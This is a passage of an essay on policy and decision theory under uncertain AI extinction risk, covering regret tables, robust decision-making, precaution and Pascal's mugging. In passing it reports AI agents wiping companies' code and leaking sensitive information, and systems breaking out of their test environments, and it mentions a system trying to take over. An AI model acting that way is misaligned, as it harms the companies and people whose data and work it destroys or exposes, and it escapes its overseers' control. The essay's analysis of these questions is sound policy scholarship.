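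They expect bracketing to favour causes with near-term benefits, and it can do so for the funder. Suppose S would change the risk by the same amount for each of the billion people in danger. If S might backfire, the committee disagrees about whether S is good for any of them. The funder therefore sets the billion aside and chooses K, because K is certain to save 1,000 people. If S can only help, the committee agrees that S is better for the billion and that K is better for the 1,000, but disagrees about which does more good in total. Bracketing then does not determine which to choose.

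A serious problem with this approach is that the size of the backfire doesn't matter. Suppose the most pessimistic member thinks S would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a trillion, an expected loss of a thousandth of a life, while the most optimistic expects S to save 100,000 lives. That disagreement is enough for the funder to ignore the effects on all one billion people, so it would choose K over S even if K saved only one life.

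## What can a government do if it trusts none of the numbers?

A private funder can set aside effects it can't assess, because it is spending its own money. A government that bans a company from releasing an AI system imposes losses on other people, so it owes them an explanation. That obligation is the main subject of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay with the imaginary forecasters F and G.

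Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, since anyone can ignore the odds. A minister who acts on a forecaster's probability has to be able to explain it to the public, and only the forecaster can provide that explanation. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a risk that may not exist.

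Narayanan and Kapoor ask what a forecaster could say to convince a sceptic. One answer is to point to past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which group of drivers it is based on, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

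A forecaster with no past cases might still have a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but that estimate doesn't show whether people could control the AI.

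That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk of extinction is serious and urgent, above all restrictions on AI development. They favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of nearer events such as economic disruption. They also accept that someone might find a better basis for the estimates, though they don't expect it.

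They seem right to demand an explanation, and most of their account of the evidence seems right too. But their conclusion follows only if a government that leaves AI alone doesn't have to explain that choice.

### Does inaction need a justification?

A reader commenting under the essay objects that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this later. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. The reader accepts policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wants governments to check that they also help if the risk is high.

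The liberal principle protects people exposed to risk as well as people who want to build things. A company that trains a dangerous system exposes everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to it. A state that allows this makes a choice that reasonable people could reject, just as it would if it let a factory store explosives next to a school. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the law usually treats freedom as the default. That works well for ordinary products, because the public can wait for evidence of harm and then sue, but it works badly if the harm might kill the people who would sue.

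Their comparison with aliens has a similar weakness. Few people would believe an unexplained forecast that aliens will land soon. But if a spaceship did land, the government would still have no reference class and no theory of alien behaviour, and few voters would accept that as a reason to leave the aliens' movements unrestricted. Today's AI is somewhere between the forecast and the spaceship. The systems exist, and some have broken out of their test environments, but nobody has built the superintelligent machine that the extinction estimates are about.

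The test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible is also very strict. Fire insurance loses money in every year without a fire, so a household that applied the test literally would never buy any. Narayanan and Kapoor probably don't mean to rule out every policy with a small downside. But a government that accepts small downsides has to decide how large they can be, and that depends on how likely the danger is.

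A government can support some policies without trusting any estimate of the risk of extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for making companies and countries better able to withstand and recover from AI accidents. He lists incidents that have already happened, such as AI agents wiping companies' code and leaking sensitive information. He expects many more, partly because of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. He also thinks that most plausible futures lie between abundance and extinction, and that a country that adopts advanced AI late but handles accidents well could overtake one that adopted it first. A government would want this resilience even if it were certain that AI could never kill everyone.

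Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a related way to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops. They too want a more resilient AI ecosystem, along with ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, and they don't try to slow progress. Governments should probably adopt cheap measures like these whatever they think about extinction. They would still have to decide separately whether to take expensive measures, because resilience to accidents might be of little use against a system that was trying to take over.

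### When precaution forbids everything

The precautionary principle in environmental law is an older way to make decisions without probabilities. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, limits this to cost-effective measures. A stronger form requires governments to act when serious harm is possible. The strongest also shifts the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity must show that it is safe.

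Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but say there is general agreement that it isn't zero. Almost any new technology has some chance of ending in disaster, so their argument depends almost entirely on the size of the harm. The weak form of the principle also doesn't quite answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask for some method behind the estimate, not for certainty.

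A harder problem is that strong precaution can forbid both acting and not acting, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued. Barrett and colleagues consider the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would stop work that brings superintelligence closer. If governments refuse to sign and the book is right, everyone dies. If they sign and the book is wrong, they may lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that don't sign or that cheat. Either choice could cause serious harm, with a probability nobody can state, so a rule against risking serious harm forbids both.

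A government that trusts none of the numbers could give priority to preventing irreversible harm, because people can restart a halted research programme but can't undo extinction. This is a good reason to treat wrongly halting research differently from wrongly continuing it. But halting research can also do permanent or lasting harm, since people may die waiting for a delayed cure, and a hostile country that gained a decisive lead might keep it for a very long time. To conclude that the risk of extinction outweighs these harms, the government still has to compare how large and how likely they all are.

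### Three policies and two futures

An invented example shows when a government can avoid that comparison. The government has three policies to choose from and doesn't know whether AI will turn out to be dangerous. Losses of money, lives and freedom are all measured in the same arbitrary units.

| Policy | Cost if danger is low | Cost if danger is high | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 65 |
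| Moderate safeguards | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Halt | 30 | 35 | 30 |

If the government used minimax regret, the rule that keeps the worst shortfall from the best choice as small as possible, it would choose the safeguards. If it applied the negligible-risk test literally, it would look only at the low-danger column and take no action. Under strong precaution about AI, it would look only at the high-danger column and choose the halt.

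Now let p be the probability that the danger is high. The expected costs are

No action: 100p
Safeguards: 5 + 45p
Halt: 30 + 5p

Safeguards have a lower expected loss than no action when p is above about 9% (55p > 5). The halt has a lower expected loss than safeguards when p is above 62.5% (40p > 25). Two ministers who put the danger at 15% and 60% can therefore both vote for safeguards without finding out which of them is right.

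But by extinction people mean something much worse than a catastrophe that costs about three times as much as a needless halt. If the high-danger costs are 1,000 for no action, 500 for safeguards and 50 for the halt, the greatest regrets become 950, 450 and 30, so the halt is now the minimax regret choice. No action has the lowest expected cost when p is below about 1%, safeguards when p is between about 1% and 5.3%, and the halt when p is higher.

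Estimates of the risk from AI fall in all three bands. The next table uses three medians from earlier sections as values of p: 0.38% from the superforecasters of 2022, 3% from the AI experts in the same tournament, and 20% from the concerned group of 2023.

| Policy | Expected cost at 0.38% | At 3% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | **3.8** | 30 | 200 |
| Moderate safeguards | 6.9 | **19.9** | 104 |
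| Halt | 30.1 | 30.6 | **34** |

Each estimate leads to a different policy, so the choice again depends on the number. Minimax regret gives a definite answer only because it ignores p, the probability of high danger. It would still select the halt if p were one in a million, even though taking no action would then have an expected cost of 0.001 and the halt would cost 30.

The medians don't fit p exactly, partly because the concerned group was judging a broader set of catastrophes than extinction. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor points out a more serious mismatch, which is that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, but forecasts of AI catastrophe already include the forecasters' guesses about what people will do to prevent one. With asteroids, it is easy to imagine nobody acting and estimate the risk from there. AI companies, however, work on making their systems controllable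 as part of making them sell, so there is no obvious "no action" case to start from. Someone who says 3% because they expect governments to act may think the risk is much higher if governments don't.

Still, break-even figures can partly satisfy the demand for an explanation. A minister can tell voters that moderate safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of serious danger is above 1%, and show how that figure follows from the costs. Voters and companies can use evidence to challenge some of those costs, such as the price of safety tests and the length of the delays they cause. They still have to judge whether the chance is above 1%, but that is easier than choosing a number from 0.38% to 20%.

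### Running plans through many futures

Governments have more than three policies and far more than two futures to consider. Robust decision-making is a method for problems of that size, and much of it comes from RAND, where analysts in the early 1980s had detailed computer models of combat. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Robust decision-making, which came later, uses imperfect models to find out how a plan could fail.

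It has five steps:

1. The people affected by a decision agree on their goals, and list the available policies and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures on a computer, without first saying which futures are likely.
3. They look for what the bad results have in common. Safeguards might fail mainly in futures where AI improves quickly and nobody outside the companies can test it before release, for instance.
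4. They revise the policy to protect it against that combination, and run it again. Often the revised policy is adaptive: it starts with certain actions and names the signs that would trigger others.
5. Everyone compares what the surviving policies give up in some futures to do better in others, and the decision-makers choose.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as an alternative to planning around a best estimate. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) adds that the method can help people with different interests learn from each other and build agreement. They can sometimes agree on what to do while disagreeing about what will happen.

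In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends the method for AI. He thinks planning around a forecast leads either to gridlock, if people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, if they agree on one that turns out to be wrong.

Revising the policy can help in the invented example with the higher stakes. The government could start with safeguards and monitoring, and halt development if a warning appears. Let this adaptive plan cost 10 if the danger is low, which allows for some false alarms. If the danger is high, there is a 90% chance that a warning comes in time and the late halt costs 60. Otherwise the cost is 500, the same as for safeguards alone. The average cost in the high-danger future is

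0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 500 = 104

The adaptive plan then has the lowest expected cost for any p from about 1.2% to 27%. People who put p at 3% and people who put it at 20% would now choose the same policy, although someone who puts it at 0.38% would still prefer no action. This is the best case for robust decision-making, because people who disagree about p can agree on a better option, even if improved forecasts might never have settled their argument.

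But the plan depends on the new 90% figure. Someone who puts the danger at 20% should prefer an immediate halt if the chance of a timely warning is below about 84%. Someone who puts the danger at 3% should prefer the adaptive plan to safeguards alone if that chance is above 37%. Barnett and his co-authors would probably put the chance of a warning much higher than Yudkowsky and Soares would, and we can't check those figures either.

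There is little evidence on how well robust decision-making works for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls its suitability largely untested, though it also describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for very uncertain, safety-critical decisions. Planners have used robust decision-making for water supplies, flood defences and climate policy, where they have usable models. Hydrologists know how a reservoir fills and empties, so a simulated drought can reveal something the planners hadn't noticed. Nobody has an equally good model of how a law affects the behaviour of advanced AI, so a simulation may only reproduce the assumptions put into it.

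### A hundred climate models

Economists have many models of climate policy that disagree, so it is a good example of what changes when planners minimise regret instead of averaging across models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published parts. The versions differ in their assumptions about population and economic growth, how the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, and what carbon dioxide removal can achieve.

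They found the best emissions policy for each version, which gave them 100 candidates. They tested every candidate in every version, 10,000 combinations in all, and calculated the regret for each combination. The candidate with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% don't reach zero until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and doesn't exceed 2.6°C in any version, compared with a worst case of 5°C across all the combinations.

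The result is so strict because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. In the worst cases it causes about fifteen times as much. The highest regrets come mostly from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so that losses build up over decades.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that does best on average if all 100 versions are equally likely, and it reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They present this as the difference between averaging and avoiding regret, but I'm not sure that explains the whole gap. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare, because the best possible result in each version is fixed. Yet the candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero by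 2050. Part of the gap may arise because the equal-weights policy was calculated separately and wasn't one of the 100 candidates.

Rennels and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Its policies never change as people learn more, it includes few models of what cutting emissions costs, and it leaves out climate tipping points. The lack of learning would matter even more for AI, where a policy fixed today could be badly out of date within a year.

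Avoiding regret does not always favour strict rules. It did for climate because the worst shortfalls came from doing too little. In the first invented table it favoured moderate safeguards, and it would favour leaving AI alone if the worst shortfalls came from doing too much.

### Forecasts as scenarios

RAND has also published a review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review states at the front that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. This calls for some caution, because the review says that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and those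 organisations include the companies that made these models.

The review finds that forecasts from several methods have moved earlier, but it gives little weight to any specific date. It recommends that governments treat forecasts as scenarios and prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that public policy can't depend on one forecast of progress through 2030, and proposes conditional controls that governments keep revising.

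Planners who use this method still have to judge probabilities roughly, though they don't have to defend a precise figure. Sarma and colleagues want them to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and calling a scenario plausible means making a rough judgement of how probable it is.

The review also examines a popular argument that governments should prepare early because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will merely have paid early for experts and testing laboratories, which are useful anyway. But the review notes that regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never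 made. People can also use the argument to justify almost any spending on safety, since they can always cite a catastrophe it might prevent.

Sarma and colleagues resolve this by recommending investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. For security measures, they say governments should assume that AGI will come at the early end of the plausible range, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. So they accept the argument when preparation is cheap. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help governments decide on a halt, which would be very expensive if the danger were low.

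They also want governments to name developments that would make them reassess their plans, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The review attributes this partly to the difficulty of choosing thresholds in advance, and to disagreement about what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

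One could also conclude that governments tend to ignore warnings unless they have committed themselves to act. The adaptive plan in the invented example needed a 90% chance of a timely halt, which depends on both the monitors spotting the danger and the government acting on it. If there were a 95% chance that the monitors would spot the danger in time, but only a 60% chance that the government would act on the warning, the chance of a timely halt would be 57%. Someone who put the probability of danger at 20% would then be better off with an immediate halt.

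### Who chooses the futures?

A method that doesn't ask for probabilities gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list of futures. Adding one future to the high-stakes example can reverse the result. Suppose a halt at home lets a less careful country build dangerous AI first. In this future, taking no action costs 200, safeguards cost 150 and the halt costs 1,000. The halt's greatest regret rises from 30 to 850, while the greatest regret for safeguards is still 450, so safeguards are now the minimax-regret choice. This gives people who want a halt a reason to leave the future off the list and companies that oppose a halt a reason to include it.

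Climate economists have argued about such choices for decades. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes Martin Weitzman's proposal to change one model so that 6°C of warming destroys half of the world's output, which greatly raises the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon. Economists also disagree about how much less a harm should count for each year that it lies in the future. The same model multiplies a harm's weight by 0.985 for each year, so a harm a century away counts for about 22% of its size. Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 0.999, which raises that to about 90%. Temperature records can't settle this second dispute, because it is about what we owe to people who aren't born yet.

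A list of possible futures can also leave one out without anyone noticing. Sarma and colleagues say that support for American AI research should continue whatever one believes about the arrival of AGI, because stopping and starting is costly and other countries might pull ahead. This recommendation holds for all the arrival dates they consider, so it is robust to that uncertainty about timing. It isn't robust to uncertainty about safety, because it doesn't hold if faster research makes a catastrophe more likely, which is the future that supporters of a halt are worried about.

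Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing the actions they would take in a given scenario and what would trigger them. They might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, so that no company or agency could control the list for long.

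A rotating panel should make capture harder, but its members would still be technical experts, and some of the choices are about values. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) argues that deliberation suits policy problems like AI, where people disagree about the aims as well as the facts. If the people a halt would harm and the people who fear a catastrophe could each add futures to the list, neither group could win by leaving one out. This would also partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification, since citizens could see which future determined the result and debate it.

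But the list can't include every possible future. Under minimax regret, a single future in which a halt or safeguards lead to disaster can decide the result, however far-fetched it is. The panel therefore has to exclude some futures as too unlikely, and to do that it needs some idea of how unlikely a future must be before it is left out.

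## Should very small probabilities of very large outcomes be ignored?

A panel that leaves a far-fetched future off its list is treating that future's probability as zero. Nothing in the expected-value formula allows this, because a large enough outcome can make up for any probability above zero. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used this fact in the seventeenth century to argue for believing in God. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and if he doesn't, they lose only some earthly pleasures. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes Pascal's summary: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If p is the probability that God exists and c is the cost of a devout life, the expected value of believing is

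p × ∞ − c = ∞

for any p above zero. Evidence about God therefore makes no difference unless it brings p to exactly zero. The same sum also favours any rival god who promises heaven to different people. It even favours tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, since half of infinity is still infinite.

### The mugger without a gun

The problem also arises when the payoffs are finite. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a modest promise. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, Pascal replies that he doubts the man has that much money.

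The mugger then claims to have magical powers and says he can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days for it. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, so he hands over his wallet.

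The mugger hears Pascal's probability before he names the reward, and he can promise as much as he likes. Pascal could protect himself if his credence fell faster than the promise grew, as it does in Karnofsky's correction, but it would have to keep falling however large the promise became. If Pascal thinks there is even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that someone exists who can deliver any number of days, the mugger only has to promise more than 10³⁰ days. Anyone willing to make a large enough claim that nobody can check can therefore control a person like Pascal.

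Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague. The stranger says that the brewery supplying the pub also develops vaccines, and that the £2 from one more pint will keep its laboratory running long enough to save humanity. The descendant gives this story a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, the pint saves an expected ten lives. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but the pint would still save an expected tenth of a life, which is very good value for £2.

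### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Philosophers call Pascal's attitude fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure good. Preferring S to K doesn't make the funder a fanatic, because the funder might still refuse a lower probability, whatever the payoff.

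Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why fanaticism is hard to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than one time in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

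There are only three ways to respond:

- Be reckless, which is Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical, and accept the final ticket.
- Be timid, and at some point refuse to give up a sliver of probability for any increase in the payoff, however large.
- Give up transitivity, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

One objection to timidity starts with a raffle that gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can change the machine so that, once activated, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is clearly an improvement. If she makes a thousand such changes, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller, the activated machine saves an enormous number of people 99% of the time and nobody otherwise. The chance of saving anyone has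 fallen from 10% to 9.9%, yet every step was an improvement. Someone who is timid about these probabilities has to deny that at least one of the steps was an improvement.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks we should accept the reckless option, at least for moral choices. He gives little weight to the feeling that it is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, some people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

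One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose someone would take a one in a million chance of saving a trillion lives over saving one life for certain, but would save 1,000 lives for certain over a one in a million chance of saving any number, however large. Multiplying the lives on both sides of the first choice by 1,000 then reverses the preference, although the probabilities and the ratio of lives stay the same. That is hard to explain if each life matters equally. The person could avoid the reversal by always refusing the one in a million chance, however small the certain benefit, but then a tiny change in probability somewhere has to matter more than any number of lives.

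Another argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Suppose a funder puts a ceiling on value by counting N good lives, across all of space and time, as worth N/(N + 1,000,000). If the people saved by K or S were the only ones who ever lived, K would be about a hundred times better than S. If another billion people had once lived good lives in a distant galaxy, S would be about five times better than K. So the funder would need to know the history of distant galaxies to choose between two programmes on Earth. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem. The philosophers Russell and Goodsell have objected to the argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

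These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but so does accepting it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, so anyone who pays the mugger is also committed to something like Pascal's wager.

People may not have to choose between being fanatical and anti-fanatical. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a middle position called permissivism, on which a person's preferences can be incomplete and needn't be either. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can stop using it when it does. Most of us probably do this, but a funder who agrees still has to decide how large the values must be before the tool fails.

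### A ceiling on value

Putting a ceiling on value stops the mugger. Once his promise is close to the ceiling, he can't increase it enough to make up for Pascal's low credence that he will keep it. Kosonen also points out that the standard axioms behind expected-utility theory imply a ceiling, so someone who defends unlimited value can't rely on theorems that assume those axioms.

Kosonen shows that a ceiling has another drawback besides the dependence on distant galaxies. If each person's welfare adds to the total in the usual way, a ceiling on the value of that total can favour an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. A ceiling also has little bearing on S, which is already capped at a billion lives. It would favour K only if a funder thought that saving a billion people was worth less than a tenth as much per life as saving 1,000.

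### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The other common remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

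Monton argues that we live only once, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a 1 in 2 quadrillion gamble until it pays off. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so if they all take such gambles, some will win. That is a good reply for odds of 1 in 100,000, but at Monton's odds, eight billion people would each have to gamble 250,000 times to expect a single win. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a lot to assume when deciding how to spend a charity's budget.

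Buffon's threshold rules out S, because S has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. But suppose 1,000 funders each face the same choice and the effects of their programmes add up. If they all choose S, they lower the risk by one percentage point and save an expected 10 million lives. If each ignores its own small effect on the risk and chooses K, they save 1 million.

Kosonen gives a similar example, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. She concludes that people should consider what they can achieve as a group. A commenter on a summary of her working paper objects that nobody controls what the rest of the group does, so a person who cares about consequences should consider only the options they have. Even if the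 commenter is right, the objection doesn't justify ignoring probabilities below a threshold. A funder who multiplies 1 in 100,000 by a billion lives gets the right answer without considering the other funders.

### What exactly is improbable?

The 1 in 100,000 is the chance that S prevents the catastrophe. The catastrophe itself may be much more likely. Suppose its probability is 1% without S and 0.999% with S. Both probabilities are above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so S keeps its full value if the funder ignores only unlikely outcomes. If the funder instead ignores small chances of making a difference, S loses that value. The two versions of the rule therefore lead to different choices, even with the same threshold.

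| What the funder ignores | The relevant probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely outcomes | Catastrophe this century, about 1% | S |
| Unlikely outcomes, listing each day's catastrophe separately | Catastrophe on a given day, about 1 in 3.65 million | K |
| Unlikely situations in which its choice matters | S makes the difference, 1 in 100,000 | K |
| The best and worst 1 in 10,000 of outcomes | Catastrophe this century, about 1% | S |

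The view in the second row is the least reasonable. Kosonen's example is a pandemic that ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. The probability is tiny for that hour and for every other hour, but it would be mad to ignore the whole risk for that reason. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that the results of ignoring improbable possibilities unavoidably depend on how one divides them up. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable. Nobody thinks a ticket holder should therefore ignore all the prizes.

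A threshold also exaggerates small changes that cross it. Suppose S lowers the risk from 10.5 in 100,000 to 9.5 in 100,000. The funder counts the original risk in full and then treats the remaining risk as zero, so it credits S with saving 105,000 lives instead of 10,000.

The last row of the table shows tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas devised to avoid the problem of dividing outcomes. The funder ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, except to break ties. A catastrophe with a 1% chance is too likely to fit within the worst 1 in 10,000, so it still counts. But Kosonen says people who use this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

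### Weitzman's fat tails

Economists ran into the mugger's problem when they tried to calculate the cost of climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman proved that under certain conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Suppose losing 90% of the world's income has a badness of 10, losing 99% has a badness of 100, losing 99.9% has a badness of 1,000, and so on. If each of these disasters is a hundred times less likely than the one before, each contributes a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely as the one before, each contributes five times as much, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme.

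Weitzman argued that limited data tend to produce fat tails. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, a few observations can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks, and averaging over all the possible widths raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. In the worst case, the calculation would imply that society should give up almost everything it has to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Weitzman thought economists should instead put a limit on the loss in their calculations, and warned that their results might then depend mostly on where they set it.

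William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard climate-economy models, replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The probability distribution must have a fat enough tail, and the harm must grow without limit as income approaches zero. If economists accepted the second condition, they would also have to recommend spending almost unlimited sums to prevent other tiny risks of extinction, though no society spends that much on them. He also thought governments could learn about a climate disaster and cut emissions before it was complete.

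His reply works against an infinite total, but a finite total can still depend mostly on disasters that nobody has observed. With S, the cap of a billion lives prevents this. For human extinction, the cap depends on whether we count the eight billion people alive now or everyone who might ever live.

### Are arguments about AI Pascalian?

The risk of an AI catastrophe is not tiny on most estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability 38 times Buffon's threshold, and the median AI expert one 300 times the threshold. The exceptions include the public's "1 in X" answers about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' figure of 1 in a million for extinction from AI by 2030. (Someone who looks only a few years ahead could therefore ignore the risk at every check, even if it is substantial over a century.)

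The change that one person or grant can make is much smaller. Kosonen estimates that spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers the probability of extinction this century by 1 in 10 billion, which is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but above Monton's. She assumes that the risk is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of it. She considers this conservative, but nobody has a record of how $1 billion of safety work changes the chance of extinction, so the 1% is harder to estimate than the risk.

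Kokotajlo (2018) finds it difficult to reject long-term projects because of their small chance of making a difference without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it naive to call the people behind these projects victims of Pascal's mugging, and just as naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. However, a voter can estimate the effect of one vote from past elections, whereas a donor to AI safety has no such record.

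A donor can argue for AI safety without counting future people. According to the summary of Kosonen's paper, $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves 2.5 lives. At that rate, $1 billion would save 250,000. The table compares this with $1 billion spent on AI safety, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Lives saved if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Share of the risk it must remove to match the nets |
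|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Kosonen's assumption) | 80,000 | 3.1% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | 0.8% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 2,400,000 | 0.1% |

By the forecasters' median estimates, AI safety can beat malaria nets even without counting vast future populations. But nobody can check the figures in the last column against experience, and a grant might save nobody. This argument has the ordinary problem of weak evidence, which ignoring probabilities below some threshold wouldn't solve.

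### Ten quadrillion people who may never exist

Many arguments for reducing AI risk do count future people. If the population stays at 11 billion, people live for 80 years and humanity lasts a million years, Kosonen calculates that 140 trillion people are still to come. Her $10,000 would then save an expected 14,000 lives.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticised the "nontrivial probability gambit", thinks such calculations contain several mistakes. One is to ignore the risk that humanity will die out later. Let r be the risk of extinction in each century and v the number of lives per century. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of lives, including this century's, is

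v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

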